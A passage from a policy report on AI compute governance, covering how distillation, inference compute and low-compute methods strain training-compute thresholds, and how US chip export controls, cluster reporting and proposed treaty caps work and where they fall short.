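| Judging the student's answers | – | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Teacher writing training text | – | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 6.0 × 10^25 |
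| **Total** | **3.2 × 10^24** | **5.3 × 10^24** | **6.5 × 10^25** |
| **Compared with 10^25** | 32% | 53% | 6.5 times |

The total compute is 20 times what the student's own training run used, and nearly all of it went into training the teacher. A count that adds text generation and judging to the student's run, but leaves out the teacher's training, therefore reaches only about half the EU threshold.

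Adding the teacher's training compute to every student's total would be a bad fix, though. A 1-billion-parameter model that the same teacher trained for a phone keyboard would also have a total of more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. So would 50 other students, and the regulator would count the same operations each time. A developer that generated its training text with another company's model, as Microsoft did for phi-4, usually couldn't calculate the total.

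It would be better to require the developer to name every model that contributed and say whether it served as a base model, a teacher, a writer of training data or a judge. If any teacher is above the threshold, the student should get a capability test. The distillation clause that New York dropped from its RAISE Act came close to this.

Thomson is a real example of a model with large upstream compute, though its developers avoided large-scale distillation. Chen and colleagues counted 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves out the pretraining of Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 17 billion active parameters. If that model trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the counted total.

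Even the combined figure is only about a third of the EU threshold. Yet Thomson averages 78.5 percent on its developers' set of benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The set leans heavily toward legal work, and Thomson's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, so the average doesn't mean Thomson is as capable as Opus 4.8 in general. But it does show that a developer can bring a model close to much stronger ones in a chosen field without getting near the threshold. The final training run cost under $450,000, although the whole project cost about $40 million.

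### More capability after training ends

A finished model can become more capable without any change to its parameters. It can reason for longer, try a problem several times, or use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how extra compute affects AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. *More compute, more capability* describes the experiments, which covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI ran the agents at token limits from low to high and recorded how many tasks they solved at each limit.

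| Tasks | Lower limit | Higher limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million tokens | 10 million | Performance about 25% higher |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| Short cybersecurity challenges | 2.5 million | 50 million | The best models go from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks |
| Healthcare questions | Usual limit | Above it | No further gain |

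The hours in the third row are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes 80 percent of the time. About 8 percent of the cybersecurity challenges were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

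AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. It compared the tokens agents used on 78 of its own cybersecurity challenges and 211 software tasks from METR with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the model look weaker than it is.

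The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in cybersecurity time horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra compute. But on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set, newer models do worse than their predecessors.

The healthcare result shows where this stops working. Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. The gains are therefore largest in hacking, one of the dangers compute thresholds are meant to catch.

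Tools are even harder to fit into a compute count, because they can improve a model without adding to its training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 scores significantly higher with tools than without them. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

### Putting inference into the formula

Adding inference operations to the training total would barely change it. Suppose an agent uses 50 million tokens on one task, running a model with 32 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and ignoring the extra compute needed to process long texts, that takes 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. The total would be almost the same even if the agent could now finish a task seven times longer.

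Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose adding logarithms instead:

**capability measure = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

The weights a and b measure the gain from each tenfold increase in the two kinds of compute. This fits evidence that scores often rise by a roughly fixed amount each time either kind grows tenfold.

The ratio of b to a determines how much training compute a given increase in inference can replace. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which would count unusually heavy inference toward the training threshold, suggests that in mathematics and coding, five to six tenfold increases in inference can replace three to four in training. That makes b about 0.6 times a. Raising an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a 20-fold increase, would then raise the score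 as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would get the same score at the higher limit as a model of the same size trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the lower one, though only the second is above the EU threshold.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call their formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect", and it would be hard to write into law because b seems to vary by task and model. AISI's healthcare result implies that b is close to zero for some tasks, and the same experiments suggest that it is larger for newer models. A regulator would have to test a model to learn its b, and could use the test result instead.

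It's also unclear whose inference compute should go into the formula. If it is the compute that users consume, one customer with a large budget could push a model over the threshold long after its release. If the regulator picks a standard number of tokens for everyone, the second term is the same for all models of a given size, so the formula again compares only their training compute.

Inference compute is better accounted for in capability tests than in the legal count. AISI now tests models at several token limits and checks whether performance has stopped rising before it draws conclusions. A law that requires testing could require the same, which would cover longer reasoning and repeated attempts without a formula.

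### What a regulator could see

Some researchers want rules that apply when people use a model, in addition to rules on training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to do this and rates how close each one is to practical use, based on evidence from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them.

Providers collect detailed usage data for billing and security. All four record each request's input and output tokens and track hidden reasoning tokens separately. They also know which account sent the request and, with some gaps, which region handled it. The region is where the provider routed the request, which may not be where the chips are.

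No provider in the review reports the energy used per request or gives outsiders a way to verify that a particular model produced a particular answer. Ansari thinks cryptographic proof of this still needs basic research.

The largest gap is models that run outside these services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider sees the tokens. They can also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Ansari found no method adequate against a government determined to hide its activity. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

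It is also hard to infer a user's purpose from token counts. Someone who uses 50 million tokens on one task might be breaking into a network or fixing their own company's software, and finding out requires reading what they wrote, which intrudes on their privacy. A careful attacker could avoid standing out by spreading repeated attempts across many accounts. Even one long task might be split this way, since the user's own software can keep the record of the work and continue it from another account.

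Regulators could still use the totals to set token limits for capability tests. Providers know how many tokens their heaviest customers use, and a test that stops well short of that number will miss things those customers can already do.

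## Testing a rule against methods that need little compute

Even if a regulator counted the compute used at every stage of training, including the teacher models, the judges and the generated text, some methods would still fall far below any threshold because their total compute is very small. If such a method produced a model with a dangerous ability, changing the threshold would not help.

A compute threshold can't usefully go much below 10^23 FLOP, because at least 324 models had probably passed that level by 2025 and most of them were harmless. The rule therefore fails if a method reaches a worrying ability with less than 10^23 FLOP and without help from a much larger model.

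### Better training data

Developers can raise a model's test scores without using more compute by choosing better training text. Researchers at Apple tested one way to do this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They took practice questions from standard tests and a sample of 10 million web documents, and scored each document by its similarity to the closest question. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict those scores for the whole collection of documents, and kept the top tenth of the text.

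Researchers compared ways of selecting training text by training more than 500 models with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Their selected text cut the compute needed for a given average score by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text, and by 1.8 to 2.8 compared with the best existing filters. Serious developers already filter their data, so the smaller saving is more realistic. With that saving, a developer could match a 10^26 run with about 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25 operations. That is below California's threshold, but a somewhat lower threshold would cover it.

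Specialized models gain more from text selection. On a set of grade-school science questions, the saving over unfiltered text was tenfold. When the researchers selected text to match only MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the model scored 53.0 percent on it, compared with 48.9 for a model whose text matched all ten tests. But its score on trivia questions was lower, at 25.3 compared with 40.4, as was its average over the ten tests, at 56.9 compared with 62.3. A developer who wanted one dangerous skill could therefore produce a model with a lower general capability score, and an audit that ranks models by that score could miss it.

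A model can also look up passages from its own training data while it answers. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found that, on average across five models, this raised MMLU scores by the same amount as 4.86 times the pretraining compute would have. For the largest model, the factor was only 2.88.

In *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports higher accuracy across 13 languages for the same training compute. But its curation included generating more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which also takes compute.

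Small runs may benefit less than the headline rates of progress suggest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, discusses nanochat, an open-source project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better use of the hardware (2.5), better learning algorithms (5) and better data (8). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, which on his figures fell by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

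On this evidence, better data is a form of drift, and a regulator can respond by lowering the number.

### Search with a formal checker

Hybrid systems join a neural network to a conventional program that searches for answers or checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are the best-known examples. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It had trained on 80 million problems, and for hard problems it generated variants and trained on them before trying again.

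In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a small system of the same kind at Charles University in Prague and trained its billion-parameter network from scratch. For each goal in a proof, the network suggests several next steps. Lean runs each step, rejects the invalid ones and returns the smaller goals that remain. The network also estimates how much of the proof is left, so the search can concentrate on promising branches. Finished proofs become new training data.

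One full training run of NanoProof took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, including the final test but not the preliminary experiments. The system solved 50.8 percent of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn from olympiads and undergraduate courses, with 16 attempts at each. It outperformed two earlier systems of its type, which used about 7 and 90 times as much compute.

However, NanoProof doesn't show that Olympiad-level mathematics takes little compute. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 63,000 times as much as NanoProof. That includes 500 chip-days of extra training for each of 244 test problems, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP per problem, a hundred times NanoProof's total. Without this extra training, AlphaProof's total is still about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures assume the chips ran at their rated speed, so the true totals are lower, but AlphaProof was clearly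 a large project.

NanoProof also can't solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Provers built on large language models do much better on MiniF2F, with scores as high as 99.6 percent. NanoProof learned from about 97,000 problems that others had already translated into Lean, mostly by machine, and its compute total leaves out that translation.

The 2026 systems rely more on large models. *h1* (2026) compares the h1 prover with DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on six problem instances from mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The h1 prover uses a language model to review failed attempts and redirect the search. It solved five of the six at least once, but every attempt at the sixth hit Lean's time limits. The comparison measures cost by the price of the tokens processed, which excludes the compute used to train the models.

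A search also depends on the quality of its checker. NanoProof found 12 false proofs that an early version of its Lean interface accepted. Hacking has a reliable checker, because an attack either works or fails, so a regulator should watch for small hybrid systems in hacking first. NanoProof's results cover only mathematics, and they don't show that a small network trained from scratch can find serious software flaws.

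### Very small networks and new designs

Transformers compare each token with the others in the text. State-space models instead keep a running summary that they update with each token, so they need less compute to process long texts. Several alternatives like this have roughly matched transformers without clearly beating them, and developers often combine the two designs.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, and tested it on ARC-AGI. This is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The model scored 45 percent on the first version and 8 percent on the harder second version, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

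The model starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds. In each round, the same small network updates its working notes several times and then revises the answer (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and used two networks that ran at different speeds. Later analyses suggest that most of the predecessor's gain came from the repetition (*Universal Reasoning Model*, 2025). *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) combines the recursive approach with state-space layers.

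The usual factor-of-six formula would understate the training compute of a recursive model, because the model uses each parameter many times per answer. The total can still be very small. Four Nvidia H100 chips running for three days, which is plausible for training a network of this size, perform roughly 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^23.

These models also have a narrow range of abilities. Developers train them from scratch on the competition's own puzzles, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes, so the models can't write a sentence or a line of code. Large models have since passed the tiny network's score on the second version of ARC-AGI by a wide margin. The tiny network's score shows that a test can make a narrow system look more capable than a general one, but it doesn't show that general ability takes little compute.

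### Narrow models for biology

Biology has the clearest example of a useful and possibly dangerous ability that needs little compute. The training compute of RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already far below the threshold of 10^23 operations that the revoked US executive order set for biological models.

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calculates that training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, based on four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, and cost about $10,000. This implies about 19 trillion operations per second per chip. At the V100's faster 16-bit speed of 125 trillion, the total would be 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, still only about one-fortieth of the biology threshold.

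The table shows what else a regulator would catch by lowering a threshold far enough to include RoseTTAFold.

| System | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10^20 | Predicts protein shapes |
| NanoProof | 3.8 × 10^20 | Proves school and undergraduate theorems |
| Standard 7-billion-parameter model in the Apple data experiments | 5.9 × 10^21 | Answers simple exam questions |
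| HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier hybrid prover | 3.4 × 10^22 | Proves similar theorems to NanoProof |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | Writes general text |

A threshold at that level would apply to a university theorem prover and to many of the test models in a single data experiment. The 2023 paper reasonably concludes that compute controls are impractical for most biological design tools. RoseTTAFold is not a weapon, and using any such tool for harm also takes laboratory skill. But if a similar model had a dangerous use, its training compute would not distinguish it from thousands of harmless models, so a rule would have to refer to what the model does or the data it was trained on.

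### Could general ability be cheap?

So far, the systems that need little compute have been narrow. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a general system could also need little compute, and that such a system would make most compute rules nearly useless.

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure, and the genome that specifies it is small. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He infers that a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists, that language models don't have it, and that their developers compensate with enormous compute and engineering.

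The next step is to estimate how much compute the brain uses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an equally capable machine would need. At most about 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, so he takes 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative limit. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

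Byrnes therefore guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At their rated speed, one gaming chip would take almost eight years to do this and 100 would take four weeks. Renting the chips would cost about $14,000 at the price Heim and Koessler used.

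Byrnes expects that, if this is right, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and knowing the location of every large data center would help governments only slightly. He also thinks regulators would get little warning, since it might take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that far exceeds human ability.

Each step can be challenged. A reply to the hardware essay accepts the figure for signals per second but objects that the signals are highly sparse and that graphics chips run brain-like circuits very differently from a brain. Counting one signal as one operation may therefore badly understate the hardware needed. The brain shows that an efficient learning system is possible, but not that anyone will find its algorithm soon. Neuroscientists have been looking for it for decades, and Byrnes himself thinks general AI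 will probably take 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes go undiscovered for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He concedes that this is rare for technologies that could make a lot of money.

The strongest reply from defenders of compute thresholds is that developers also scale up methods that need less compute. NanoProof and AlphaProof use much the same kind of search, but AlphaProof had tens of thousands of times more compute and solved Olympiad problems. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found the same of most past gains in pretraining efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent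 Algorithms* takes this as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute won't work.

If the pattern holds, the most capable models will still be those trained with the most compute, and a regulator who watches large developers will usually see a new ability in their models first. That doesn't make a small model with the same ability any safer. The argument also depends on a large developer finding the method before a small group does, which Byrnes doubts.

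Data on existing models can't settle this argument, because it concerns a method nobody has found. No compute threshold can guard against such a method. The possibility that someone will find it is a reason not to rely on a compute threshold alone, especially in rules meant to last for decades.

### What compute still limits

Scores from existing models are direct evidence of how much existing methods can achieve with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from about 5,000 open-weight models and tested roughly 2,400 more, released up to March 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that only 2 percent of models exceed after post-training.

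They then checked whether a boundary from one period still held for the next period's models. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Yes |
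| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems | 53.9% | No, it keeps rising |

The boundary rises steadily with compute, even though base models with more compute sometimes score lower than smaller ones. This supports thresholds, because a regulator cares more about the best model someone could make with a given amount of compute than about the average one.

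Mathematics is the exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to only 52 percent, and larger models kept their lead. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the table's mathematics figure for that level of compute was probably out of date by 2026. However, the newest gains came mostly from the models with more compute, and the smallest models showed little sign of improvement.

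The stable results have limits. Zhang and colleagues count only the base model's pretraining compute, so gains from extra reinforcement learning appear as a higher score with no added compute. They also tested every model with the same leaderboard procedure, which may not let reasoning models reason for long enough. OpenAI's o1 results on GPQA showed that a little extra training can raise scores a lot, so a boundary that looks stable for open models may be less stable for frontier models. None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous ability directly.

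### Where a threshold still works, and signs that it has stopped

A compute threshold still works as a first filter for dangers that need broad knowledge, such as guiding an amateur through the many unfamiliar steps of making a biological weapon. Small models still trail larger ones on tests of broad knowledge, and no system in this section acquired that knowledge with little compute. The threshold will still have to fall as methods improve.

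A compute threshold is a weaker filter for mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can check the result and small models have improved quickly. A regulator should test models directly for these abilities, including some models well below the threshold. A general compute threshold does not work as a filter for specialized biological models.

The easiest sign of a break to measure would be a sudden rise in the number of models above the capability boundary. Zhang and colleagues expect a new kind of training method or architecture to show up this way. If developers release 200 models in a given compute range in one year, about 4 should score above the boundary. If 15 do, the cause is probably not chance, and the regulator should find out what those 15 have in common. If they are copies distilled from a stronger model, the cause is already known.

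This check is affordable. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries at about 20 percent of the full testing cost, and at 5 percent on GPQA and MuSR. A regulator could run it every year, replacing the general benchmarks with tests for dangerous abilities.

It would be more worrying if small models caught up with large ones on tests of broad knowledge, because compute has mattered most there. It would also be more worrying if a tiny network trained on one kind of puzzle solved a different kind without retraining, because that would suggest its ability was no longer narrow.

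A regulator can also check how a new method's advantage changes with training compute. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as Gundlach's group increased the compute. If a new method gave the same large saving at 10^20 FLOP as at 10^24, small groups would get the full benefit, and the usual reassurance that such gains depend on scale would not apply.

Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly. This work would not appear in records of chip sales or large training runs, so a regulator who wants early warning needs staff who read the research and can repeat promising small experiments.

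## Testing chip export controls, cluster reporting and training caps

Regulators can also target the hardware used to train AI models instead of the models themselves. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China. The Biden administration planned to require owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Some researchers want a treaty that caps training runs worldwide and puts most AI chips under inspection.

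Officials can apply these rules without knowing anything about a particular model, so a developer can't escape them by leaving a stage of training out of its count. But the rules rest on the assumptions that capable models need many advanced chips, that governments can see large clusters, and that a country with more chips will have better models.

### How the United States measures a chip

US export rules classify a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

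**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length**

The formula has a 2 in it because a multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication plus one addition. Nvidia's H200 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip does twice as many per second, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. This avoids a weakness of California's count, which treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

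The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H200 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. Without this measure, a seller could stay under a TPP limit by making small, efficient chips and selling more of them. The third measure, memory bandwidth, is how fast the chip can read its own memory. It matters most at inference, when a chip often spends longer fetching data than calculating.

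The government added these measures one at a time, as Nvidia designed chips to fit the previous limits. The original rule of October 2022 restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its flagship H100 but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and introduced performance density, which ended H800 sales. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

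| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just under the limits in the 2023 rule. The rule required a license for moderately dense chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, or 1,600 or more if their density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It is poor for training but good at running finished models, because it reads memory faster than the H100. The US government required licenses for it in April 2025 and relented a few months later.

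### What US rules allow in December 2026

The main rule on chip sales to China is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP of around 36,000, still face a presumption of denial.

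Exporters have to certify that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount of it that the seller has shipped to US customers. That limit grows with US shipments, so nobody needs to update it. But it applies to each product separately, so it doesn't cap the total compute that reaches China.

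*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Their US licenses reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but China requires most of those chips to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, so the quarter's sales to China were less than half a percent of that total.

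The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the licensing requirement for these five countries if they meet reporting requirements.

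Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the cutoff for "significant" at 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. The rule adds up the chips in data centers that operate as a linked network, so an operator can't get under the cutoff by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

Congress may go further and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months under the AI Overwatch Act, which was not law as of December 4. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill.

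### The diffusion rule and its limit on model weights

The Biden administration's last chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. It set up a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allowance of about 790 million TPP each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

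It also would have required developers to get a license to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. The reasoning was sound, because chip controls don't help if a rival can copy the finished model. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

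The 10^26 threshold would have worked badly. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, so their weights would have needed no license. The rule also exempted a closed model if someone had published a model trained with more compute. This exemption could only loosen the control as open developers used more compute for training, but the control should tighten as methods improve.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including its control on model weights. As a result, US chip policy now relies almost entirely on hardware controls.

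### Reporting clusters and capping training

President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered computing clusters, regardless of their use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, with network links between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters, with the network threshold raised to 300 gigabits per second. It hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

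Proposed international agreements would limit training itself. The treaty draft by Scher and others would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the ban, it would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Other proposals include an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would halt chips when they reach a set number of operations.

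To compare these lines, we can calculate the largest run that each one allows on a cluster just below it:

**largest run = operations per second × seconds × utilization**

The table assumes a 90-day run at a third of the chips' rated speed.

| Rule | Line | H100 equivalents | Largest run just below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reporting, 2023 order and 2024 proposal | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
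| Remote access, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Treaty draft | 16 H100s | 16 | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP |

The owner of a cluster below the reporting line could still perform more than 10^26 FLOP every quarter, since a 10^26 run needs about 39,000 H100s for 90 days. The 2023 order therefore needed its separate threshold for training runs.

### Do capable models need many advanced chips?

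The best-known case against chip controls is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in late 2024. The H800's weak point was its slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between them. Training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final run at $5.6 million.

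This is weaker evidence against controls than it first looks. An H800 has the same rated computing speed as an H100, so the 2022 rule had let through the chips that mattered. DeepSeek's cost figure also excludes its earlier research and experiments. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, roughly 25 times as many as it used to train V3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips, not money.

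Drift still weakens the controls, because a restricted developer needs fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, forecast that by 2027 developers who had to use older chips would pay about ten times as much for training, if the controls worked perfectly. He expected them to reach frontier capabilities two to three years late. The two figures fit together if the developer waits for better algorithms to make up the difference:

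**delay = ln(cost penalty) ÷ ln(g)**

Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, so a tenfold penalty would cause a delay of about 28 months. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the same penalty causes a delay of only 15 months. At 20-fold a year, which is closer to the rate for followers, the delay is nine months. The controls could therefore impose the full tenfold penalty and still cause a much shorter delay than Scharre expected.

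Chip rules can also miss training runs and research experiments. TPP measures a chip's speed but not how long its owner uses it. A Chinese company renting 757 H100-class chips would be just under the November limit. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so those 757 chips could do the same work in about five months if they had enough memory and ran as efficiently. Research experiments are even easier to keep under the limit, since a company can run them separately at several unconnected data centers.

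A developer can also benefit from training done on someone else's chips by fine-tuning a published model or distilling a stronger one. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Controls on weights could have addressed theft of a closed model, but they wouldn't have stopped a customer from collecting its answers to train another model.

A break between capability and training compute would be much worse for chip controls than for a training threshold. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could train on about a hundred gaming chips, a country under controls would already have enough hardware. Tightening the limit on total processing performance (TPP) would not help, since the government can't recall chips that people already own.

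### Can governments see large clusters?

Large AI data centers can mostly be found today because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Barnett notes that a fairly small number of them hold most AI chips, weighted by performance. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites experiments in which software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody in those experiments was trying to hide the training.

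A regulator that can find large clusters may still monitor the wrong ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government that monitored only those five would have missed more than half.

Even a small share of untracked chips could be enough for a very large training run. One percent of 20 million H100 equivalents is 200,000 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at a third of their rated speed. Smuggling therefore matters much more for a training cap than for a disclosure law, because one hidden run could defeat a cap, while a disclosure law can still work if some chips are missing.

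Drift reduces the size of the cluster that a government needs to find. If the compute required falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 39,000 chips for 90 days this year would take about 1,100 chips over the same period two years from now. That many chips could fit in an ordinary commercial data center, where their power use would stand out much less.

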